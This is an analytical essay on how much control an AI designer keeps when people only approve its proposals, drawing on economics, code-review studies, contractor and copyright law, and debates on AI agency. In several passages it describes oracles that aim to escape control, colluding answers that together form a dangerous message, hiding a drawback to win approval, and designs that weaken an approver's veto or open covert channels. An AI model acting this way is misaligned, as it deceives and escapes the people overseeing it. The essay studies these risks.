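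A small bias can even help if the designer must make an effort to learn what a site needs. In Ball and Gao's model, the principal can encourage this effort by banning the decision the agent would make without it. If a designer who hasn't studied the site would install a motor of size 0.6, the company bans sizes close to 0.6, which gives the designer a reason to find out whether the site needs a larger or smaller one. The ban also hurts the company, but less when its own best guess is some distance from the designer's. Under certain assumptions about how burdensome the effort is, the company therefore prefers a slightly biased designer to an unbiased one.

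Delegating one kind of decision requires much less trust than delegating all of them. A company can sensibly let an AI system choose motor sizes, for example, without believing everything it predicts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal and an agent who want the same thing but may hold different beliefs. The principal does at least as well by delegating every possible decision as by deciding herself only if she trusts the agent totally. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects the same.

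### Counting latitude in bits

Motor size is a single number, but a design has many separate features, so latitude can also be measured by counting the designs that pass. For the 20 open firmware choices, the count is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The latitude in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is 20. A new test that half of the remaining designs would fail removes one bit.

The approver's influence can be measured in bits too. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. If the designer submits eight versions and the company picks one, the company has made a three-bit choice, and up to 17 bits remain with the designer. If all eight versions have the same open interface, the company has no choice about the interface. To settle all 20 choices by picking from a list, the company would have to see more than a million versions. Asking 20 yes-or-no questions would be far easier, but only if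 the company knew what to ask.

Counting bits overstates the designer's influence when some of the choices affect nothing that matters. Suppose 19 of the 20 choices concern the names of variables, and the last is whether the remote interface runs any program or only a few commands. The latitude is still 20 bits, but if the company doesn't care about names, only one of those bits matters to it. Names would matter if another program read them, because the designer could then use them to send that program a message.

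The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm or good a designer's steering does, since one bit could settle the colour of the controller's case or whether a thousand pumps depend on the same cloud company. It is better used as an upper limit on how finely a designer can steer.

### Giving an AI system fewer possible answers

Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting an AI system's influence by limiting the number of bits it can send. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control and will give any answer that leads to its release.

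One of their two proposals is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a list. People write the list so that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's escape. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no. If people need more varied answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

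A design is a very long answer by this standard. Firmware of 300 kilobytes contains 2.4 million bits, although only a tiny fraction of the possible files would run a pump. To keep the answer short, the water company could have engineers prepare 32 controllers and ask the AI system to choose one, which is a five-bit answer. But then the company gets nothing that the engineers hadn't already thought of. Armstrong acknowledges this kind of drawback in *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. People can't ask a restricted oracle whatever they like, or have a long discussion with it to clarify terms.

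Armstrong's example in the post is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle names one project, the funders pick another at random, and the oracle earns its reward if its choice has done better after a year. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits, the same amount of freedom the designer has in choosing the firmware. But people proposed the projects, whereas the designer wrote the million versions of the firmware, and nobody at the water company has read them. The safety of a short answer therefore depends on who wrote the options as well as on the answer's length.

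The oracle has some influence even when people write the list of options. A commenter on the post pointed out that if a hostile AI system would later reward the oracle, and one option would lead people to stop that system, the oracle would recommend a different option.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions whose answers can make themselves true. If an oracle predicts which share will rise most and investors then buy it, the prediction has partly caused the rise. Requests for designs always have this problem to some degree, because people build the design that the AI system proposes.

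### What the models take for granted

Both economic models assume a designer with preferences, which AI designers may or may not have. The delegation results require only a consistent bias in one direction. A language model that oversizes motors by 0.1 because its training examples did so causes the company the same loss of 0.0100 as a designer with a motive, and a cap helps just as much. The agenda-setter result also requires the designer's proposals to depend on what the approver would be left with after rejecting them. The designer must propose 80 when the old controller allows 20, but only 55 when it allows 45.

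The delegation model also assumes that the principal knows the direction of the bias. A cap doesn't stop a designer from making motors too small. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a person who doesn't know whether an AI adviser wants to help or harm them. The harmful adviser can lie, but to avoid detection it must give a report that fits what the person already knows. A designer with bad aims is in a similar position, since it can choose freely among the designs that pass.

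Another assumption is that the approver sees the property in question. The company sees how much remote access a proposal allows, and in the delegation model it can enforce a limit on motor size. It cannot enforce a limit on a property that it doesn't measure, so the designer can reach any value that the acceptance set allows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, connects this to the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information.

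Finally, each model in its basic form covers one decision, but an AI system may submit thousands of designs to the same approver. This repetition can help either the system or the approver.

### Thousands of approvals

A designer gains an advantage from being able to try again after a rejection. Suppose the company's ideal is equally likely to be 45 or 50, and the designer doesn't know which. If the status quo is 20, the highest value the company will accept is 70 or 80. With one attempt, the designer does best by proposing 70, which is certain to pass, because proposing 80 gives an even chance of 80 or 20. With two attempts, the designer can propose 80 first and then 70 if that fails, for an average of 75. This works if the approver judges each proposal on its own, but an approver with an ideal of 50 who expected the second offer would reject 80 to get 70.

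*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) analysed repeated votes of this kind. According to Ladha and colleagues, its model implies that an official facing uncertain turnout should start high and come down with each new vote. In Oregon, the officials barely came down. Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts, and officials then resubmitted 16 budgets unchanged, raised three slightly and cut only ten by more than 2%. Voters eventually passed a budget in every district. Ladha and colleagues suggest that parents who feared a closure were more likely to turn out for later votes, and that some opponents may have changed their minds. Oregon law allowed at most eight votes a year, whereas an AI system can resubmit a design as many times as the approver will look at it.

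The approver can also set a requirement for many designs together. Suppose the company buys motors for 1,000 sites from the same designer and knows that the right sizes average 0.5. It can require the sizes in the whole order to average 0.5. The designer still prefers every motor to be 0.1 larger, but it can't enlarge one without shrinking another, so it does best by following the sites' needs. The average loss falls from 0.0087 with the best cap to about 0.0001.

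But the company has to be right about the average. If the sites need 0.6 on average, the same rule makes every motor about 0.1 too small, and the loss returns to about 0.01, the same as with full freedom. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier results in which linking decisions through budgets, rankings or quotas helps the principal. It then considers a principal who knows nothing about how the right choices vary or move together. Under some symmetry conditions, such a principal gains nothing in the worst case from linking the decisions and can treat each one separately. An approver with years of records could use a quota, but would have little basis for setting one for a new kind of design.

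Repetition also makes promises more credible. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004), a long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents, much as a company might deal with a new copy of a model for each design. The principal can't bind itself to accept a decision, but breaking a promise would affect its dealings with later agents. When the agent's bias is small, it is often best in their model to let the agent decide up to a threshold.

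Romer and Rosenthal's official can't change the fallback for any one approval, because the law sets it. A designer that supplies a series of controllers influences the fallback, because each controller it delivers becomes the fallback for the next proposal. Suppose the company's needs change. If its current controller has readable firmware and can be adjusted to a level of 45, the company would refuse any new proposal above 55. If the controller has a locked chip and stays at 20, the company would accept 80. So a first design that is hard to change weakens the company's veto over the second, even if the designer didn't intend this, and the acceptance test doesn't measure how easily people can change a design.

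Small choices can also add up across designs, so a thousand approvals with 20 bits of latitude each leave up to 20,000 bits to the designer. Armstrong and O'Rourke show why checking each answer separately may not be enough. Suppose people think any message of up to five bits is safe, but they need a ten-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its reward depended on later events. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend settling each reward before asking the next question, and splitting problems into parts that people can verify separately.

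A similar problem can arise between two approved designs. A pump controller that accepts commands from any device on the network may be acceptable if no device sends commands, and a sensor that broadcasts a few spare bytes may be acceptable if no device reads them. If an approver passes both, the sensor can use the spare bytes to control the pump.

### More than one designer

Competition removes much of the agenda setter's power in simple cases. Romer and Rosenthal compare their official with two candidates for office, who both end up offering the level of spending that the median voter wants. Suppose two designers each want the water company to choose their controller. If one proposes 80, the other can win by proposing 79, and they keep making lower proposals until both reach 50.

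This depends on each designer wanting to win. If both only want as much remote access as possible, no matter who supplies it, neither gains by undercutting the other, and both can stay at 80. Two copies of the same AI model might behave like this if they shared a goal. Even without a shared goal, they might submit similar designs, because repeated attempts by one model often behave identically. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether limited competition for the power to propose would bring the result to the median voter's ideal or let proposers keep some of their advantage.

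Competition also works only on what the approver compares, so a contest on price would still cost the controller its second sensor.

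## Who decided the features that the approver never checked?

When the water company approves controller B, it also accepts the locked chip, the cloud account and the open interface, none of which its tests checked. One view is that these count as the company's decisions, because it could have refused the controller. Another is that nobody decides something they never considered. Economists and judges have had to choose between these views, and they have mostly favoured the second.

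### The right to decide and actual control

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled the difference between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model a principal has the formal authority to choose a project, and an agent may make proposals:

1. The principal tries to find out what each project is worth and succeeds with probability E. The agent tries too and succeeds with probability e.
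2. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best.
3. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes the one he likes best. She accepts, because their interests overlap enough to make his proposal better than doing nothing.
4. If neither succeeds, they do nothing, since a project picked blindly could be disastrous.

The agent therefore has real authority, or effective control, with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose he is informed 90% of the time. He then gets his way in 45% of cases if the principal is informed half the time and in 67.5% if she is informed a quarter of the time, though her right to refuse is the same in both cases.

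The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model wins even though the voters know exactly what he is proposing, whereas Aghion and Tirole's agent wins because the principal doesn't know enough to object. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal who supervises many agents learns less about each one, so the agents gain real authority. An agent who expects fewer refusals works harder to find good projects, so the principal may even benefit, and following proposals can be a sensible policy.

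Their principal either knows what the projects are worth or doesn't. Someone who approves a design usually knows some of its properties well and others not at all, so the approver and the designer each have real authority over part of it. The water company has both formal and real authority over the price of controller B, but only formal authority over its interface.

### How much reviewers look at

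*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

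| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed careful reading, so the figures don't measure what the reviewers knew. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers usually reverse a change after a visible fault appears, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture maintainability.

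*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects and found that 61% received no review. AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest, so a person reviewed only about 16% of the total. In projects that also had human pull requests, a person reviewed the two kinds at nearly the same rate, about 30% for AI and 31% for human. Human reviewers' comments differed more between the two kinds. About a quarter of those on AI pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on human ones.

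Those figures include proposals that projects never accepted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that reviewers explicitly took part in 15.4% of the agents' pull requests that were merged, either by giving feedback that led to revisions or by making edits themselves. In the study of build files by Ghammam and Almukhtar, most merges came immediately after the automated checks passed, with no human changes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI pull requests that received no comments in popular Python projects. Accepted and rejected ones had similar effects on complexity, code quality and security, so those properties don't seem to have decided which were accepted.

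Researchers disagree about whether scrutiny is rising or falling. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during 2025. They approved 27.9% of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit explains the change but can't rule out that the code improved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in another collection of projects. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, matching the share for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent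 reviewer, and less if not.

Some reviewers clearly exercise control. The maintainers in the March 2026 study would have rejected about half of the AI edits that passed the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human code. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, 61% of human pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged anyway, mostly by their authors, compared with 12% of unapproved agent pull requests.

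### Reading without finding out

A reviewer may read a change and still not learn which design choices it contains. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review, then worked out by hand how practitioners think AI is changing it. Many practitioners say that AI code looks clean and professional, and that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also say that the reasons behind the code are missing. A reviewer can ask a human author why a function works as it does, but there may be no person who had a reason for an agent's code. The reviewer then has to guess the intention before judging whether the code fulfils it. According to these accounts, a team can end up with code that nobody understands, even though many people approved it.

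These are opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test. But the missing reasons matter a lot for unmeasured properties. An approver can test the pressure without knowing why the controller works, but to notice that it lacks a second sensor, somebody has to ask what the designer assumed would happen if the first one failed.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests. They looked to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and to whether a person was clearly accountable for the change.

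A record of approval may not show whether a person made the decision. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Manji, the technical lead of a London start-up, examined its records for the weeks when it required approval from somebody other than a change's author. His account had approved 86 pull requests, and an AI agent had submitted every approval. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the judgement to the agent. He kept no note of which, and both look the same on the platform. This is one small company describing itself, but any system that records only the account would be unable to tell the two apart.

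### The approver as a job description

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five roles that a user can have. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The essay defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without the user, which is separate from how capable the agent is.

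In the essay's running example, a user asks for a research report. At the approver level, the agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the sources, research questions, data and analysis. It interrupts the user only when it is stuck, for example when it needs a password, or when it needs sign-off on something consequential. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a format it has already chosen, and offers others if the user refuses. At the consultant level, it might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

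The user in this example makes the final decision about bullet points, but the agent has chosen the evidence the report will rest on. The essay recommends this arrangement for work with many low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would wear the user out. It leaves open how to prevent rubber-stamping and how a misaligned agent might exploit a user who has stopped paying attention. It also argues that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

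### A helicopter hatch that opened outward

In lawsuits over military equipment, American courts have had to decide what an approval covers. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and that other equipment blocked its handle. Sikorsky replied that the government had approved the design.

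In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The law protects officials' discretion to weigh safety against military needs, and the Court didn't want lawsuits against contractors to undermine that discretion. Justice Scalia explained in the majority opinion that the first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in question. Without the third condition, a contractor could gain by withholding what it knew, since the approval would still protect it from liability.

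The opinion gives two examples of purchases that wouldn't qualify. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in that feature. In both cases the government accepted the whole product and could have refused it, but it didn't choose those details.

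The Court sent Boyle's case back for the appeals court to clarify its ruling, and left open how much attention counts as considering a feature. A federal appeals court took up that question a year later in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), which arose from the deaths of five Navy divers in a diving chamber aboard the submarine *Grayback*. General Dynamics had designed the chamber, and Navy employees had signed its drawings. The company argued that the signatures were approval.

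The court disagreed. It reasoned that if officials accept a contractor's decisions without substantive review, the contractor is the one exercising discretion. The court wrote, "A rubber stamp is not a discretionary function". A signature on the approval line of a drawing is therefore not enough. The contractor also has to prove that the review took place, so a missing record counts against the party that made the choices.

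An approver can make a feature its own decision by examining and accepting it, even if the designer came up with every detail. In *Kleemann v. McDonnell Douglas* (1989), another appeals court accepted the defence for a Navy fighter whose landing gear had failed, because the Navy had been closely involved throughout the aircraft's development.

### Who chose the means

Contract law makes a similar division that doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. A design specification sets out which materials the contractor must use and how to do the work. A performance specification states the result and leaves the method to the contractor. In *J.L. Simmons v. United States* (1969), the Court of Claims described a contractor under a performance specification as "selecting the means and assuming a corresponding responsibility for that selection".

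The rule also works against the buyer. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor building a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard had to reroute a sewer. The government's plans specified the new sewer's size, material and position. The contractor followed them, the sewer burst after heavy rain, and the excavation flooded. The Supreme Court held that the government, by specifying the sewer, had implicitly promised that it would be adequate, and that the contractor was not responsible for checking the plans.

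Many contracts mix both kinds. In *Blake Construction v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court explained that a specification's type depends on how much freedom it leaves the contractor, whatever its label. The water company's criteria are performance specifications for pressure, power and cost, and leave the other properties to the designer. If the company had required the log to go to one particular cloud service, it would be responsible for that service's failures.

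The water company isn't a military buyer, so *Boyle* wouldn't apply to it directly. But under the courts' reasoning, the answer would differ between features of the same controller, depending on how the company handled each one.

| Feature of controller B | What the company did | Whose choice, on the courts' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Single pressure sensor | An engineer compared it with a two-sensor version and accepted it | The company's |
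| Locked chip | A manager signed the drawing without evaluating it | The designer's |
| Cloud service for the log | The order asked only for a log | The designer's |
| Open remote interface | Engineers discussed it and agreed, but the designer hid a known danger | The designer's, as far as the danger goes |

A company might object that it knowingly left the choice of cloud service open because it didn't care which one the designer picked. In that case, the company decided to delegate the choice. It can be at fault for delegating carelessly, but the designer still chose the service.

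### What a prompt leaves to the machine

A closely related question in copyright law is whose creative choices a finished AI output contains. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. It treated prompts as instructions that convey ideas, while the AI system determines how the work expresses them. It drew on the rule that commissioning a sculpture and describing it in detail doesn't by itself make someone its author.

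The Office illustrates this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture follows many of the instructions, but the system filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't mention. It also added an unrequested human hand to the cat to hold the newspaper. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't change the Office's analysis, because the system still fills in whatever each version leaves out.

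Choosing a favourite among several outputs doesn't make the user its author either. Some people had argued that adopting an output is enough, much as an artist keeps the splashes of paint that turned out well. The Office replied that the artist controls the paint, the layers and the movements, while the user picks from options they didn't control. An approver who receives eight versions of a controller and takes the best one is in the same position as that user.

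Users can still count as authors for what they contribute. The Office accepts that a person may own their edits, their creative arrangement of AI-made parts, and any text or drawing of theirs that remains visible in the output. In 2023 it registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* on this basis, protecting the author's text and her arrangement of the pictures but not the individual pictures, which an AI system generated.

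Later rulings have confirmed part of this. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, so a computer scientist couldn't register a picture with his AI system as the only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court didn't decide whether he could have been the author himself, because he raised that argument too late. An artist who had used at least 624 prompts to make a picture filed *Allen v. Perlmutter* in Colorado in 2024, and that case directly raises the question about prompts. Courts elsewhere don't all share the Office's view. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user as the author of an AI-generated picture because his prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic choices.

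Copyright protects expression, not function, so it doesn't cover what a pump does when its sensor fails. Under the Copyright Office's approach, the cat's human hand has no author, since the user didn't create it and a machine can't be an author. Contract law rarely leaves a feature with no one responsible for it, because somebody has to pay for the flooded excavation.

### Answering for a feature and intending it

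The contractor cases depend on having a contractor to sue. General Dynamics could lose money over its diving chamber, which gave it a reason to test the chamber, buy insurance and warn the Navy. An AI designer has no assets to lose, so a duty to warn can't motivate it in the same way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline pay.

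If an AI system designed controller B, the responsibility would therefore fall on people, such as the system's developer, the firm that sold its services or the approver. If the approver is the only person nearby, the law may hold them responsible for choices they had no real control over. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, connect this to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they can't understand or control. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. *The End of Code Review* (2026) would hand most reviewing to AI agents and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and cases where a named person must be legally accountable. There would still be someone to sue, but whether a human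 had made the decision would depend on how much that person looked at, as it did for the Navy's signatures.

Even when people review a design properly, the party that chose a feature may also not be held responsible for it. If the government approves a feature after real consideration, the choice is the government's. But if the contractor then wins on the *Boyle* defence, an injured service member usually can't sue the government either, because of a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, so neither pays damages.

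None of these legal tests depends on whether the designer wanted the feature. Under a performance specification, the contractor is responsible for its selection even if an engineer copied it from an old drawing without thinking. Aghion and Tirole assume an agent with preferences, but a system could have the same control over the outcome without any. The program that evolved Thompson's circuit determined which tone would produce the high voltage, though it had no preference between them. An outward-opening hatch can come from a deliberate trade-off, a habit or a failure to think about water, and a manufacturer without a defence would be liable in every case.

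## Does latitude make an AI designer an agent?

Anyone who wants to predict what a designer will do next needs to know why it chose a feature, even though a court doesn't. If an AI system gave controller B its open remote interface because most controllers in its training data had one, the water company can solve the problem by adding a test that forbids open interfaces. If the system chose the interface to get access to the company's network, it still has a reason to look for another way in after that test is added.

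Writers on AI have argued since at least 2012 about whether a system that only proposes things can have aims like this. One of the earliest arguments compared such systems to a route planner.

### Software that shows its results and stops

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI systems far more intelligent than people. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave as one reason that the institute seemed to assume such a system would be an agent pursuing a goal. Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, pointed out that most software isn't like that. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

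Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, along with the alternatives and what each would lead to, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software, they can have the program report instead of act. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it is a category error to say that it "wants" something, so users needn't expect it to deceive them deliberately.

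An AI designer that hands over a drawing and waits for approval seems to fit this description. But Karnofsky's driver can see the whole route and compare it with others, whereas a water company that receives 300 kilobytes of firmware and three test results can't see most of what it is accepting or what the alternatives were.

### What a powerful search can return

The institute's researchers replied that a program can't score every possible answer to a hard problem. Even some route-finding methods save time by guaranteeing only that the route will be within a certain margin of the shortest. The way the program searches then determines which of the routes inside that margin the driver sees. On harder problems, the answer depends even more on which solutions the method finds easily. The user's goal therefore determines only part of the answer, just as the water company's criteria determine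 only part of the controller's design.

They also doubted that users could check the answers. A chess program may choose a move by searching billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a disease, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as promised. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a powerful search for anything that meets the stated criteria may return a solution that nobody intended and that people can't assess, even if the program only searches.

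These replies show that a tool can be dangerous, not that it is an agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, for instance, applies regardless of what the searcher intends.

### A list of options can steer its reader

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong argued that even a list of options can be dangerous. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering, with options that include curing all diseases and killing everyone. The choice would be easy if the plans were labelled that clearly, but real plans would consist of steps like funding a laboratory, running an algorithm and emailing a politician. Readers would have to rely on the tool's summary of where the steps lead.

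The tool therefore needs a rule for what counts as a good summary, and a flaw in that rule can do as much damage as a flaw in an agent's goals. If a good summary is one that people will later agree with, a plan that changes their minds scores well. People can't correct the rule by comparing summaries of real plans, because they don't know what the plans would do. They could correct it using toy problems, but a rule that works there may fail on a plan that affects the whole world.

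Armstrong also pointed out that a plan achieves its goal only if people finish it. If the early steps are obviously harmful, people will stop, so a search for effective plans favours those that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. Plans can use the tool itself as a resource, so the search also favours plans that bring people back to it for more advice. A designer that searched for the best pump performance over ten years might produce firmware that only the designer could service, even if it had no desire for repeat business.

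All this assumes that the tool scores a plan by what will happen once people have read it. Commenters on Armstrong's post noted that a program could instead report which plans would work best if somebody carried them out, whether or not anyone is likely to. Drexler makes the same distinction. An AI system that optimizes advice for its results must also optimize the advice for acceptance, but it gains nothing by manipulating the client if it optimizes for the results on condition that the client accepts.

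Suppose an AI system can offer the water company either of two controllers. The better one has a drawback that puts some managers off.

| Proposal | Value if installed | Chance of acceptance | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better controller, drawback stated | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Better controller, drawback hidden | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Weaker controller, no drawback | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |

A system that maximizes the last column hides the drawback or, if it can't, offers the weaker controller. A system that maximizes the value if installed offers the better controller and gains nothing by either hiding or stating the drawback, so whether the report mentions it becomes a free property. Drexler's rule therefore removes a reason to mislead the client but doesn't add a reason to be candid.

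Drexler warns that competition can undo even this. If developers succeed by attracting users, the systems that spread may be those that give the most appealing advice, just as the most popular news stories are often false.

### Design as a set of separate tasks

Drexler also argues that a design service doesn't need an agent, even if it is far more capable than human engineers. He divides the work into tasks, much as engineering organizations already do:

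1. One component talks to the client and turns words and sketches into an informal description.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, which the client can refine.
3. A search generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including tacit constraints.
4. A library stores the results for later projects.
5. After the search, AI-supported screening compares the design with its competitors, and experience with the finished product informs future designs.

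None of these components has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world. Each must also do its own job efficiently, which Drexler thinks leaves little room for anything else. People stay involved because the service includes finding out what they want. Models that predict human approval could help by including standard features by default, such as an alarm for a dead sensor, and by raising concerns the client has overlooked.

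This is a good argument that design doesn't require an agent, but it doesn't show that existing AI designers aren't agents. Current coding and chip-design systems generally rely on one broad language model for most of these tasks. Drexler's last step also creates a loop, because experience with finished products influences the next design system. If a developer keeps whichever versions produce the best-selling designs, the process selects for effects on customers, even though no single component does. Drexler accepts that human oversight isn't enough to prevent enormous problems, since a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them. He lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

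### Four marks of agency

Whether a designer is an agent depends on what counts as one, and researchers don't agree. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) says there is no widely accepted definition and borrows a list of properties from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

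- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

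For example, someone who writes a literature review with a search engine has to type queries, choose papers and take notes. A system that produces the whole review from a topic is more agentic, partly because the user no longer chooses the papers.

Latitude supplies underspecification. The water company set three limits without saying how to meet them, so any system that delivers a passing controller has a high degree of underspecification. Requiring approval reduces directness of impact, because the design changes no pump until somebody accepts it. The reduction is large if an engineer studies the design, and small if the company accepts anything that passes automated checks, as projects seem to have done with most of the build-file changes that Ghammam and Almukhtar examined. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) defines agents differently,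 as acting with limited external control, but under that definition the answer also depends on how closely people review the designs.

Approval and latitude don't settle the other two characteristics. A designer trained to pass tests acts as if passing were its objective, but this doesn't show whether it has any objective for the untested features. It is also unclear whether it plans beyond the current design. A designer with a long-term plan might lock the chip in one controller to weaken the company's veto over the next, but one that answers each request separately could also lock it for no reason.

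Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, the ability to work without an operator. A factory robot may run by itself for months, but it affects only the product it is making, so they don't consider it an agent. The pump designer is almost the opposite, since it needs permission every time but can influence anything its controllers connect to.

### Would it choose differently if the effects were different?

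Chan and colleagues ask only whether a system acts "as if" it had an objective, so their list does not easily distinguish a habit from an aim. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter definition, in which a system counts as an agent if changing the consequences of its actions would change how it acts. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximize its profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

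Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because the floor is icy it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

and if it chooses left, 30%. Now suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 10%. Left becomes the 70% choice, and a mouse that learns this and switches is an agent. A mouse that always turns right did equally well before the change, but it wouldn't switch.

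Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for identifying a system's goals. An experimenter changes how one thing affects another, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its choices change. The experimenter then repeats the test with the later effects cut off. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changes in the ice wouldn't alter its choice, so the position was only a means. If the mouse still responds to where the cheese is when getting it has no further effects, the cheese is the goal.

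A designer is consequence-sensitive if it would choose differently when its choice had different effects in the world. For the pump controller, the question is whether the designer would still include an open interface that gave no access to anything.

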